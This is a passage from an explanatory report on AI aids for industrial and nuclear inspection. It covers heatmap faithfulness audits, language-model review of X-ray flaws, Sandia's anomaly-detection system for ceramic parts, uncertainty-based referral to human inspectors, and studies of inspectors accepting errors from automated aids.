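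The team trained four types of network three times each and tested the heatmaps on 594 images per type. DenseNet and ResNet are convolutional networks. ViT and Swin are transformers, which divide the image into patches and calculate how much weight to give the other patches when processing each one. ViT compares all the patches at once, whereas Swin compares patches within small windows and keeps a grid like that of a convolutional network.

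Grad-CAM needs such a grid, so the team used it for every network except ViT. For ViT, they used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights across layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the result.

| Network and explanation method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.511 |
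| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| ViT, Attention Rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.693 |

ResNet and DenseNet, the two most accurate networks, had the least faithful heatmaps by the deletion score. ResNet's heatmaps had almost the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. DenseNet's blob was usually in one of the lower corners, even for a wafer with its failures in the centre. The correlation between the heatmap and the failed chips was 0.04 for ResNet and 0.02 for DenseNet (0 means no relationship), compared with 0.32 for ViT.

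An inspector might not notice the problem, because the software lays the heatmap over the wafer and the real pattern shows through. A common reliability test could miss it too. DenseNet's heatmaps usually changed very little when the team rotated or shifted the images slightly, but a blob that is nearly the same for every wafer would pass that test anyway.

Jia and colleagues also tried RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the image and records how the network's confidence changes. It needs no access to the network's internals. In a check on one trained copy of each network, RISE's deletion scores were between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four. The networks were therefore relying on specific parts of the image that Grad-CAM had failed to find. RISE has to run the network 4,000 times for every image, so the team recommends it for offline audits.

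Jia and colleagues conclude that a heatmap is more likely to be faithful if its method reads the parts of the network that actually carry the information. ViT's low deletion score fits this idea, but another of their checks makes the ranking look fragile. Instead of blanking out pixels, they blurred them:

| Network and explanation method | Deletion score with blank pixels | Deletion score with blurred pixels |
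|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |
| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ViT, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |

With blurring, ViT drops from first to third and ResNet becomes the best. The team suggests that blurring a small cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it for the network to recognise, which penalises a heatmap that marks the cluster precisely. It considers blanking more suitable for wafer maps, where a blank pixel means there is no chip. That is reasonable, but most X-ray and ultrasonic images have no equally natural blank value. A supplier who quotes a deletion score for such images should say how the test removed the pixels.

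I find the fixed blobs more convincing than the scores, because they don't depend on the method of removing pixels. A heatmap that is nearly the same for every wafer can't explain the result for any one of them. An inspection company could check this in an afternoon by viewing the heatmaps for very different flaws without the images underneath.

The audit also shows that a method can work well on one kind of image and badly on another. The team repeated the audit on ordinary photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, such as metal nuts and leather, with one trained copy of each network. The networks only had to separate good items from defective ones. This time RISE did badly, with deletion scores from 0.66 to 0.94, and Grad-CAM beat it on all three networks where both were used.

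ViT now had the worst deletion score of the four standard pairings, at 0.77, so its heatmaps were the least faithful to their network. Yet they overlapped best with the real defects, scoring 0.24, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for the others. An inspector and an engineer might well choose different heatmaps based on these results, although an overlap of 0.24 is still poor for either purpose.

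No inspectors took part in the audit, so it doesn't show whether the bad heatmaps would have caused bad decisions. But it raises a question about the radiologists' heatmaps, which came from the same pairing of DenseNet and Grad-CAM that did worst on the wafers. Senoner and colleagues checked those heatmaps against two other methods and found average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. Agreement between methods doesn't show that a heatmap is faithful, because the methods can share the same error. A deletion test on the 50 X-rays would have been more informative, and could have shown whether unfaithful heatmaps contributed to the lack of any gain in detection.

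### Explanations in words

Some developers now add written explanations, which could give reasons as well as locations. *INSIGHTX AGENT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for X-ray inspection. A conventional neural-network detector proposes boxes around possible flaws. A language model that can also read images then considers whether each mark could be noise, a normal part of the casting or an imaging artefact. It confirms the box, rejects it or labels it uncertain. An inspector can read the reasons and ask questions.

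The team tested detection on 143 X-rays of aluminium car parts, such as wheels:

| System | Share of boxes that were real flaws | Share of flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1.2% | 7.9% |
| Detector alone | 92.7% | 98.9% |
| Detector with language model's review | 94.8% | 98.4% |

For every 1,000 real flaws, the review would remove about 24 false calls and lose about 6 real flaws. The loss is smaller than the variation between the detector's runs, so it may be due to chance. If the loss is real, a car-parts factory might accept it, but a nuclear plant probably shouldn't let the review delete boxes. The plant could keep the rejected boxes on the screen with the reasons for rejection, as the reactor-video software keeps anomalies it classifies as noise.

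The test images also came from the same series of parts as the training images, so the results don't show how the system would perform on a new part.

The written reasons differ from the rules of a glass-box model. Liu and colleagues present the review as a series of formulas with thresholds and weights, but explain that these represent the intended reasoning and that the language model doesn't calculate them. Instead, it judges the evidence to be strong, moderate or weak. An auditor can read that judgment but can't recalculate it, whereas an auditor of the aircraft software can check whether an echo fell by 13 decibels.

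The model also learned the form of a good report from about 100 examples, which the team prepared with the help of commercial language models and then checked. A model trained this way could probably write an equally professional report about a false call. The team describes the system as more interpretable and trustworthy, but the software's detection figures don't show whether an inspector who reads its reasons makes better decisions.

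Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people heatmaps, charts of Shapley values and other explanations of AI decisions in seven scenarios. Participants saw each type of explanation with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. The text raised their ratings of how well they understood the AI by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings of trust by 0.26 points. People with the least experience of such explanations gained the most.

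These are ratings of perceived understanding and perceived trust. Truss and colleagues did not set out to test whether people found more defects, and they acknowledge that their design doesn't objectively measure what participants understood. Higher trust is an improvement only if the AI is trustworthy. Truss and colleagues also cite earlier research in which incorrect explanations misled people even when the AI's advice was right.

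That risk is especially relevant to heatmaps. The language model in their study read an image of the explanation and some background on the scenario. If it received one of the faulty wafer heatmaps, it might write a clear, persuasive paragraph about a blob that had nothing to do with the network's decision. Researchers could test this by mixing faulty heatmaps with good ones, adding generated text to each, and counting how often inspectors accept a wrong result.

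## Ceramic parts for nuclear weapons: an anomaly map beside the raw image

The heatmaps at Siemens came from comparing each circuit board with faultless ones. Sandia National Laboratories, which makes ceramic components for US nuclear weapons, plans to inspect them in a similar way. Its May 2026 news release, *AI’s eyes to help with component inspections*, describes the new process. Jesse Adamczyk, the engineer who leads the project, gave more detail in two interviews.

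Inspectors now use a microscope to check each finished part for cracks, chips and voids, and measure what they find against a scale in the eyepiece. This takes up to an hour per part, and a new inspector needs one to two years of training. In the new process, machines scan the part and an operator reviews the images on a screen. Sandia will also scan the billets, the ceramic pieces it machines into parts, to avoid spending money on machining flawed ones.

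Corselli reports in *Catching Tiny Flaws, Preventing Big Failures* that the scanners are high-speed systems designed for semiconductor factories. Buntz (2026) reports in *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* that the optical images reach only a few microns into the ceramic. Finding the flaws inside therefore depends on acoustic imaging, which penetrates the whole part.

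### Most suspicious images first

The AI marks small regions of each image that look unusual. A web application shows the operator the raw image beside an overlay of the anomalies. The operator can zoom in, measure a mark, confirm or override the AI's finding, and label the image, for example as a crack. If neither the AI nor the operator can identify an anomaly, the part goes to manual examination or engineering review.

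The application sorts the results by anomaly score, so a crack may be the first thing the operator sees, and they can reject the part immediately. An inspector using the microscope might spend 45 minutes on a part before finding a crack on the last side.

Sorting saves less time on a sound part, because the operator has to decide that nothing further down the list matters. It also puts a crack the AI missed near the bottom, among the images an operator is most likely to skip. Adamczyk expects operators to catch the defects the AI misses, but Sandia hasn't said whether they must open every image.

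As at Ringhals, that rule determines what share of defects the AI must flag. The target in this example is for the AI and the operators together to find 99% of defects. If operators open only flagged images, the AI must flag at least 99% of defects itself. If they examine every image, accept every correct flag and find 80% of the defects the AI misses, it needs to flag only 95%.

Training on the new system takes about a week. That may be enough to learn to judge highlighted marks, but the operator may still be much worse at finding cracks the system hasn't highlighted than someone who has spent two years at a microscope. Current inspectors already have that skill, while people hired later may never acquire it.

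### Distance to the nearest normal patch

Sandia hasn't published which model it uses. Adamczyk mentioned PatchCore as an early example of the general approach, called patch-based anomaly detection. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, designed PatchCore to learn from images of sound products alone, since these are easy to collect and nobody can list every possible defect. It works in five steps:

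1. A neural network already trained on everyday photographs divides the image into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, called features. In one setup, an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 784 patches with 1,536 features each. The features come from the middle of the network, because its last layers specialise in naming everyday objects and lose track of where things are.
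2. The software does this for a set of sound parts and stores the patches in a "memory bank".
3. It thins out the bank, since 250 images would produce 196,000 patches. It repeatedly picks the patch that is farthest from those already chosen, until it has perhaps 1% of them. This preserves unusual normal patches that a random selection might lose.
4. For each patch in a new image, it measures the distance to the nearest stored patch. The largest of these distances, with a small adjustment, is the score for the whole image.
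5. It flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

For a patch with features p₁, p₂, … and a stored patch with features m₁, m₂, …, the distance is

d = √((p₁ − m₁)² + (p₂ − m₂)² + …)

Suppose that each patch has only three features, the threshold is 2.5, and the bank holds three normal patches: A (3, 2, 2) from a flat face, B (5, 0, 6) from an edge and C (1, 0, 1) from a groove. A patch with a clear crack has the features (5, 4, 3). Its distance from A is √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3. It is farther from B and C, so its score is 3 and the software flags it. The table adds two more invented patches:

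| New patch | Features | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear crack | (5, 4, 3) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | Flagged |
| Faint crack | (4, 3, 2) | 1.4 | 5.1 | 4.4 | Passed |
| Harmless polishing mark | (3, 2, 6) | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.7 | Flagged |

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) sets the anomaly threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores for sound images, so about 10% of sound images exceed it by design. If a ceramic part had 50 images with independent scores, 99.5% of sound parts would have at least one flagged image. To flag only 10% of sound parts, the threshold would have to be high enough that only about 0.2% of sound images exceeded it, and more faint cracks would then go unflagged.

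Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore on a standard set of photographs of products and materials, and it misclassified only 42 of 1,725 images. However, they had to know which images had defects to choose the threshold that best balanced detected defects against false alarms. Nearly three-quarters of the test images were defective, so the result is a poor guide to production, where most parts are sound.

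### What the operator can read from the map

In PatchCore, the overlay is a smoothed map of the distances that produce the score, so it avoids the main faithfulness problem of Grad-CAM heatmaps. The operator can see where the image departs from normal and by how much.

The software could also display the closest normal patch. For the clear crack this would be patch A, where the operator could see that the flat face has no line across it. The Siemens workers had a similar reference in their photograph of a faultless board. Neither Sandia nor the interviews mention this feature, which should be easy to add if the software records which image each stored patch came from. The software could choose only from the patches kept after thinning, so a better match might exist.

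The operator cannot learn why the patches differ. The clear crack differs from A by 2, 2 and 1 on three features, but the features have no names. An engineer can recalculate the distance but cannot translate it into "a dark line 0.3 mm long". PatchCore is only partly a glass-box model because people can follow its comparison but cannot interpret the features it compares.

The distance also doesn't indicate the type of flaw or its severity. A pencil mark on sound ceramic could easily score higher than a dangerous hairline crack. The operator has to supply the label "crack" and should remember that the list ranks images by how unusual they are, which may not match how dangerous the flaws are.

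An earlier Sandia detector could show an operator even less. In *Automatic Detection of Defects in High-Reliability Components*, Potter, Famili and colleagues (2022) also ran normal images through a pre-trained network, but kept only the average and standard deviation of each feature. They scored a new image by how many standard deviations it lay from the average. This method is compact, but it stores no example to show an operator. Averages can also mislead, because if sound parts came in a light and a dark shade, a part with an abnormal shade in between would be close to the average.

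### Flaws that look normal and sound parts that don't

The faint crack in the table passes because it resembles the flat face. Lowering the threshold to 1.3 would flag it, along with many more harmless marks. Shrinking the image can also cause missed cracks. If the software reduces an image from 2,240 pixels across to 224, a crack one pixel wide loses about 90% of its contrast before the image reaches the network. Cutting the image into full-resolution tiles avoids this.

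PatchCore can also fail to flag a normal feature that is in the wrong place. It compares each patch with stored patches from anywhere on the part, so a groove where there should be a flat face may match a stored patch of a normal groove and receive a low anomaly score.

The polishing mark shows the opposite error, where the system flags a harmless feature because it is unfamiliar. A new lamp or a new batch of ceramic could make it flag every part. More images of sound parts would help, but *What Remains Normal?* (2026) warns that even a defect-free collection can lack some normal features, such as how sound material looks near a defect.

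Contaminated reference data are more dangerous. Suppose a cracked part gets into the normal set and the bank stores a patch from it with features (5, 4, 2). The clear crack is now a distance of 1 from its nearest "normal" neighbour, so the software passes it. Thinning makes this more likely because it favours patches far from the rest, which often include defects. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) and *TailedCore* (2025) both describe this bias.

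A little contamination in the reference data can make a detector much worse. Kalantary and Khoramdel (2026), in *When More References Hurt*, built a bank of 51,200 patches from eight clean images of steel and replaced 256 of them, or 0.5%, with patches from defects. The detector's score for ranking defective patches above sound ones, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.103 to 0.076. The detector was already weak on this difficult data and they report a single run, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ceramics.

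Filtering the reference images helps, but it also discards some normal data. *SoftPatch* (2024) removes suspicious patches before the thinning step. Kalantary and Khoramdel discard the 20% of unverified patches that differ most from a few trusted images. In their test, this removed 78% of the defective patches and 14% of the normal ones. Losing unusual normal patches can lead to more false calls. On separate test images, eight verified images scored 0.141, compared with 0.106 for two verified images plus eight filtered ones.

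Sandia may find it difficult to verify its images. Suppose that 1% of parts are defective, inspectors miss one defective part in five, and Sandia builds its normal set from 250 parts that passed manual inspection. The chance that at least one of the 250 is defective is about 40%. Inspectors would have missed any defects in the set, so the AI would learn to accept the flaws they most need help finding.

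### Learning from overrides

Sandia plans to use the operators' labels to build future training data. Abbas and colleagues propose using corrections immediately. When an operator clears a false flag, the software adds to the bank any patches from that image that differ enough from those already stored. When an operator finds a missed defect, the software deletes the five stored patches closest to the defect's most unusual patch.

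They simulated the operators' decisions from the known answers and tested the results on images not used for the corrections. Each product's bank started with ten defect-free images. The corrections significantly improved detection for 12 of 15 products and significantly worsened it for none. For metal nuts, the corrected bank did better than an uncorrected one built from 220 defect-free images.

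Adding normal patches accounted for the entire gain in tests on fully trained banks, while the deletions had almost no effect. The software therefore improved when operators corrected its false calls but hardly at all when they corrected its misses, which matter more in a weapon component. If an operator mistakenly clears a real crack, its patches enter the bank as normal and could make the next similar crack harder to detect.

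Sandia would need to test any update on parts whose results operators hadn't corrected. One version, which added every patch from a cleared image, performed better on wire-grid images in the review pool but worse on new ones. An engineer who checked only the reviewed images would have thought the update had worked.

### A 99% target and no published results

As of early October 2026, Sandia does not appear to have published any test results for the ceramic system. Buntz reports that the goals are to raise recall (the share of defects found) above 99% and to cut inspection time from about an hour per part to minutes. Adamczyk's figure of about 80% for manual inspection is a general estimate for industry, not a measurement of Sandia's inspectors. The AI takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per image, so inspection time will depend mainly on how many images the operator examines.

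The formula for a run without misses requires the system to find 299 out of 299 known flaws to demonstrate 99% recall. Even a system with a true recall of 99.5% would do this only 22% of the time. If the organisers allowed one miss, they would need 473 known flaws.

Collecting that many natural flaws could take a very long time because some defects, such as inclusions (foreign material in the ceramic), may appear in one part per thousand or fewer. At that rate, finding 299 inclusions would require about 299,000 parts. Sandia therefore makes some of its own test defects, in Adamczyk's words by "taking a part and hitting it with a hammer" or by putting marks on it. Hammering is a sensible way to produce chips and cracks, but it can't create inclusions, and surface marks don't test whether acoustic imaging can find internal flaws. Sandia would need separate results for each type of defect.

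A smaller trial could still be useful. Finding 14 out of 14 similar flaws would demonstrate recall above 80%. To show an improvement over manual inspection, Sandia would have to give the same parts to inspectors with microscopes. It could also test whether the map helps operators find defects by hiding the overlay from some of them while keeping the images and their order the same.

Sandia planned to start using the system in early fall 2026 and has not announced whether it is running. Adamczyk thinks people may eventually leave the process, once the results are consistent and defects no longer get through. Ordinary production can't show which defects get through, but Sandia could find out by regularly slipping parts with known flaws into the normal workload.

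## Passing doubtful cases to a person: a framework with three safeguards

Sandia's software ranks images by how unusual they look, and the operator decides how far down the list to go. A referral system instead classifies most images without a person and sends an inspector only the doubtful ones. The system is safe only if those doubtful images include nearly all the images it would misclassify.

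In *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework*, Wiggerthale and Reich (2025) describe a visual inspection system that passes doubtful cases to a person. They accept that the model will sometimes fail, so they add warnings to it. The name R4VR comes from the initials of six steps. The developer goes through reliability, validation and verification, and the user then goes through the same three in reverse, which gives an R, four Vs and an R.

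### From hand labelling to routine use

At first, the inspector works without a model. The camera system stores every image with the label "OK", and the inspector changes the label when they see a defect. Once there are 5 to 10 images of each defect type, the developer can train a first model to suggest labels. The inspector confirms or corrects these suggestions, and has fewer to correct as the model is regularly retrained.

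The default label is a weak point. If the inspector overlooks a crack, the system labels the image undamaged and later models learn from that error.

The remaining stages are:

- **Reliability:** The developer trains two different networks, adds heatmaps and a measure of uncertainty, and decides how much uncertainty is too much.
- **Validation:** The networks classify new images. An expert reviews the doubtful ones and looks for a common cause, and the developer retrains the networks. If the risk is low, the developer can do the review.
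- **Verification:** The developer writes down when the system may work alone, when an operator must confirm its output and when nobody may use it.
- **Routine use:** The software checks those conditions, classifies each image and calls the operator if there is a warning. The operator also checks some images at regular intervals, for example once per shift.

In the original framework, a person made the final decision on every image. Wiggerthale and Reich relax this requirement for factories that process thousands of images a day, so an image without a warning normally passes without a person seeing it.

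### What each safeguard is for

| Safeguard | Failure it should catch | Signal | What the inspector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty detection | The image is ambiguous or of a rare type | The network's answers vary too much over repeated runs | Classifies the image by hand |
| Model diversity | One network has learned a quirk that the other has not | The networks choose different classes | Classifies the image by hand |
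| Explanation | The network relies on something irrelevant, such as the conveyor belt | The heatmap highlights the wrong place | Reports the problem, and the system goes back to the developer |

The first two safeguards work automatically, but a heatmap helps only if somebody looks at it. That person also has to know where the defect is to see that the heatmap highlights the wrong place, and an inspector who knows this can already see that "OK" is wrong. Heatmaps are therefore more useful for finding patterns during development than for catching single misses in routine use. They also have to be faithful, and Jia and colleagues note that most inspection papers never test this.

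### Measuring uncertainty

Wiggerthale and Reich use a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The software runs the same image through the network n times, each time with a different random selection of the network's units switched off. This produces n slightly different answers, p₁ to pₙ, and the software uses their average as the prediction:

p̄ = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n

The uncertainty is the spread of the answers. One common measure, and one of three that Wiggerthale and Reich mention, is the standard deviation:

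u = √[((p₁ − p̄)² + … + (pₙ − p̄)²)/n]

Suppose that the software runs two images five times each and records the probability of a scratch. The numbers are invented:

| Image | Five answers | Average | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scratch | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.014 |
| Faint mark | 0.90, 0.40, 0.70, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The software refers an image if u exceeds a threshold t. Wiggerthale and Reich first set t from the predictions that were correct, using a rule from box plots:

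t = Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁)

A quarter of the correct predictions have an uncertainty below Q₁, and three-quarters have an uncertainty below Q₃. If Q₁ is 0.002 and Q₃ is 0.010, t is 0.022, so the system accepts its prediction for the clear scratch and sends the faint mark to a person.

This rule limits how many correct predictions a person has to review, but it doesn't account for how many errors fall below the threshold. Wiggerthale and Reich acknowledge that some do and recommend adjusting the threshold to the risk.

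### Where to set the threshold

Let e be the share of images that the system gets wrong. If a threshold refers a share C of the correct predictions and a share E of the wrong ones, then

share referred = (1 − e)C + eE

share wrong and passed = e(1 − E)

Lowering the threshold raises both C and E. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 images, of which the system gets 40 wrong:

| Threshold | Correct predictions referred | Errors referred | Total referred | Errors passed |
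|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 48 | 32 | 80 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 144 | 37 | 181 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 480 | 39 | 519 | 1 |

Moving from 0.10 to 0.05 adds 101 reviews and catches 5 more errors, or about 20 reviews per error. Moving from 0.05 to 0.01 takes 169 reviews for each additional error caught. If an undetected error costs as much as 100 reviews, the plant should stop at 0.05. If it could cause a reactor leak, the plant should probably go much lower.

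A fair test of a referral system compares it with sending the same number of images to a person at random. In the example, 181 random referrals would catch about 7 of the 40 errors instead of 37. Treiss et al. (2020), in *An Uncertainty-Based Human-in-the-Loop System for Industrial Tool Wear Analysis*, made this comparison for images of worn cutting tools, using a simulated human expert. Referral by uncertainty improved results more than random referral at several levels of human involvement.

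The table's figures also hold only if the person judges every referred image correctly. If the person recognises only 90% of the errors, they would miss about 4 of the 37 referred at a threshold of 0.05, which is more than the 3 that were never referred. Raising that 90% to 95% would remove about as many errors as lowering the threshold to 0.01 and reviewing another 338 images. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* proposes adjusting the detail of the explanation to the uncertainty and the hazard. So far it offers two prototype screens and a plan for evaluating them.

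### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 200 images that it classifies with 95% confidence, about 10 should be wrong. If 30 are wrong, the model is overconfident. With a calibrated model, a plant can estimate how many errors it is letting through by adding up 1 − confidence over all the images that nobody reviews. The spread from Monte Carlo dropout can't be used this way without further work, since an uncertainty of 0.05 doesn't mean a 5% chance of error. Calibration alone isn't enough for choosing which images to refer. A model with 96% confidence on every image that is right 96% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its doubtful cases can't be picked out by confidence. A model calibrated on one camera may also be badly overconfident on another. Wiggerthale and Reich show that wrong predictions mostly have higher uncertainty than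 correct ones, but they don't test calibration.

### The steel test

Wiggerthale and Reich tested the framework on a public set of 12,568 labelled photographs of steel surfaces, which show either no defect or one of four types. They simulated the labelling stage by using the existing labels as the inspector's answers. Collecting 195 images of each class took about 460 manual labels, compared with about 780 if the inspector had labelled every defect unaided.

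The first two networks were 88% and 85% accurate on the test images. The automatic warnings flagged 1,665 of these images, roughly a quarter. Wiggerthale and Reich reviewed the images themselves because they considered the risks too low to require an expert. About 34% of the flagged images had unusual exposure, compared with 2.4% of the others. They also checked the unflagged images and found 67 whose heatmaps missed the defect.

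They then retrained the networks, adding altered copies of the images and training more on difficult ones, which raised the accuracies to 97% and 98%. They also set brightness limits for each class, and an image outside those limits goes to a person. The limits turn a weakness found during validation into an explicit failure mode that the software can check for.

In the final test, the combined system was about 96% accurate, and only six wrong results came without a warning. Four of those images showed sound steel and two showed defects. Wiggerthale and Reich put those two at about 0.03% of all images. Their percentages imply a test set of 6,000 to 8,000 images, so the system made roughly 240 to 320 errors and gave a warning for about 98% of them.

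This is a good result, but the paper doesn't give the share of images referred in the final test. The share must have been at least 4%, since almost all the errors were referred, and it could have been much higher. This matters because a system that referred every image would have no undetected errors.

The test was also not independent, because Wiggerthale and Reich found the exposure problem by studying the test images, corrected it and then used the same images for the final score. Photographs from another production line would probably have produced more silent errors.

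No operators took part, and the paper counts an error as caught once there is a warning. If operators had judged 90% of the referred errors correctly, about 23 to 31 would have remained after the review, several times as many as the six that came without a warning. Wiggerthale and Reich told the journal's reviewers that they had no industrial partner to test the system with in production.

*Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems* (2025), which the same team wrote a few weeks earlier, reported that the warnings caught every error. That version used a simpler set of 1,800 images and was 98.65% accurate. Even a test on all 1,800 would have produced only about 24 errors, and catching all 24 shows only that the catch rate is at least 88%, with 95% confidence. The reviewers questioned whether the images were realistic, and the warnings no longer caught every error when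 the team moved to the larger set.

The regular spot checks are unlikely to find such rare errors. At about one silent error per 1,000 images, an operator who checks 20 images per shift would find one about every 50 shifts. Spot checks are much better at revealing a sudden change, such as a failed lamp.

### Confidently wrong

Monte Carlo dropout tests whether an answer changes when parts of the network are switched off. All the parts were trained on the same data, so on an unfamiliar image the answer may be wrong and still not change.

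One of Wiggerthale and Reich's own experiments seems to show this. They gave a network only the most important pixels of each image, as ranked by the heatmap method, and gradually added the rest:

| Share of pixels shown | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 0.05 |
| 25% | About 0.28 |
| 100% | About 0.05 |

They consider this the behaviour of a reliable model, because with very few pixels the network "cannot identify the images and is certain of that". I disagree, because the network has to choose one of five classes, and none of them means "cannot tell". If it can't identify the image but its uncertainty is low, the system accepts what amounts to a guess. This would be harmless only if 5% of the pixels were enough to classify the image, and the paper doesn't report the accuracy at that point.

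The brightness limits would probably stop a nearly blank image, but a less obvious change could get past both checks. The Oak Ridge weld network that flagged nothing at unfamiliar beam angles had no uncertainty measure, and it would be worth testing whether one would have given a warning.

### When both networks fail together

In *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, a paper for the PSAM 18 conference on risk analysis, Valiaveedu (2026) argues that engineers should treat AI as a "dependent failure mode" instead of assuming independence. Failures are dependent if one makes another more likely. Valiaveedu reasons that faults in the data spread to every function that uses the data, however good the individual parts are. The paper concerns control systems in general and gives no figures for how strongly failures are linked.

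The argument applies to the two steel networks. Both started from weights trained on the same everyday photographs, and each then learned from a random half of the same collection of steel images. Using random halves helps if a few odd images would mislead one network, but not if the collection lacks a type of defect, because neither half would contain it.

Suppose that each network misses a share q of defects and that their misses have a correlation ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The chance that both miss the same defect is

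q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q = 5%, one network alone misses 50 defects in 1,000. The table shows what a second one adds if a person correctly settles every disagreement:

| Correlation | Missed by both | Extra defects caught | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 24 | 48 |
| 0.8 | 40.5 | 9.5 | 19 |

At zero correlation, the second network removes 95% of the misses. At 0.8, it removes 19%.

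The last column shows that disagreements become rarer as the correlation rises. A plant could therefore take a low referral rate as a sign of quality when the networks are making the same mistakes. It can tell the two situations apart only by testing the system on known defects.

Wiggerthale and Reich don't report how often both networks were wrong about the same image. The networks' rounded accuracies are consistent with anything from no shared errors to shared errors on about 2.5% of all images. The warnings did overlap, since the 1,665 images flagged in the first round set off 2,921 warnings. That is an average of about 1.75 per flagged image, out of a possible three (one for each network's uncertainty and one for disagreement between them).

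### Checks that fail for different reasons

A second check can be useful even if it is inaccurate, as long as it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a plant combines a network that misses 5% of defects with a crude check that misses half of them, and the misses are independent. Together they miss 25 defects in 1,000, compared with 40.5 for two networks that each miss 5% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.8. The crude check may produce more false calls, which this calculation leaves out.

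Using a different sensor is one way to get this independence. At Sandia, for example, bad lighting doesn't affect the acoustic images. But only the acoustic images can show an internal void, so it would be dangerous to reject a flag unless both sensors agreed. The system should refer a part to a person if either sensor finds something.

Another option is a check based on physics. Valiaveedu recommends a "Guardian Angel", a conventional system with fixed rules that runs beside the AI and takes over when the risk rises. A reactor's protection system is one example. Inspection has no equally simple fallback, because rules that could find every defect would make the network unnecessary, but rules can check whether the data are fit to use. The US Air Force's software for the C-130 wing warns the inspector when a signal is too weak or incomplete to judge. At Oak Ridge, comparing the beam angle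 in the recording with the angle used in training would have exposed the problem before the network ran.

Detectors for unfamiliar input address confident errors more generally. *AHM2022 DeepDoubt*, a 2022 research poster, proposes modelling what defect-free images look like and combining an outlier score with the network's uncertainty. The outlier score measures how unfamiliar an image is, which is different from how uncertain the network is about it. A faint scratch on ordinary steel may be familiar but ambiguous, while a photograph from a new camera may be unfamiliar even though the network classifies it confidently, and the system should refer both to a person.

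The simplest detector checks one measurement at a time, as the brightness limits do. It can miss an odd combination of ordinary values. Suppose that bright images usually also have high contrast, with a correlation r = 0.9. If z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which an image's brightness and contrast differ from the average, its distance from the training data is

d = √[(z₁² − 2rz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − r²)]

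An image two standard deviations above average on both brightness and contrast has a distance d of 2.1, while an image two above on brightness and two below on contrast has a distance of 8.9. Separate limits at three standard deviations would pass both images, but a limit of 3 on d would refer the second to a person.

Even this detector would miss a small defect of an unfamiliar type. In a steel image of 1,600 × 256 pixels, a crack that covers 100 pixels and is 50 grey levels darker than the steel changes the average brightness by about 0.01 levels. Wiggerthale and Reich restrict their system to defect types it has seen in training, but nobody can check that condition without first inspecting the steel.

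PatchCore compares small patches of an image with normal patches. This approach is better suited to such defects because the crack fills much more of a patch than of the whole image. It is still far from dependable on difficult surfaces, such as the steel in Kalantary and Khoramdel's test, so a plant with surfaces like these would still need a person to check images that raise no warning.

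## Telling inspectors where the aid goes wrong

A person who checks images the software did not flag is useful only if they find the defects it missed. Experiments suggest that people do this badly. Telling them in advance which defects the software tends to miss might help, because they would know where to look harder.

### Checking an automated report

The experiment closest to real inspection is in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2016) by Marija Bertović, a psychologist who worked at BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing. She asked 70 NDT trainees, 68 of whose results were analysed, to check an automated aid's reports on seven eddy-current maps of a weld on a canister for spent nuclear fuel. The maps contained 36 real defects. Bertović wrote the aid's reports herself and included seven deliberate errors: three missed defects, two wrong sizes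 and two false calls.

On average, trainees accepted 1.75 of the three misses, 0.97 of the two wrong sizes and 1.07 of the two false calls. Overall, they accepted slightly more than half of the errors, and every trainee accepted at least one.

Screen recordings of 44 trainees show that only 57% zoomed in on every indication and 39% measured every one. Those who accepted two or three of the missed defects had zoomed in less often than the rest.

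The trainees' review still raised the share of defects found from about 92% for the aid alone to 94%. But 71% of the trainees changed at least one size that the aid had measured correctly, and the share of found defects with the correct size fell from 94% to 86%.

Nobody did the task without the aid, so the experiment can't show whether the aid made people less careful. The three missed defects may simply have been hard to see. Bertović cites a mammography study that did make this comparison. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) gave experienced readers 60 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The computer aid marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 11 and missed 9. Readers who used the aid found significantly fewer of the 20 cancers it had mismarked or missed than readers who worked without it.

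Bertović also varied what she told the trainees. Half read that the aid's results were "almost always correct" and half that they were "not always correct". The wording made no significant difference to how they rated the aid afterwards, so she didn't compare the two groups' errors. In a similar experiment, 55 people checked an ultrasonic report supposedly written by a colleague. Telling some of them that the colleague had years of experience made no significant difference to their ratings either.

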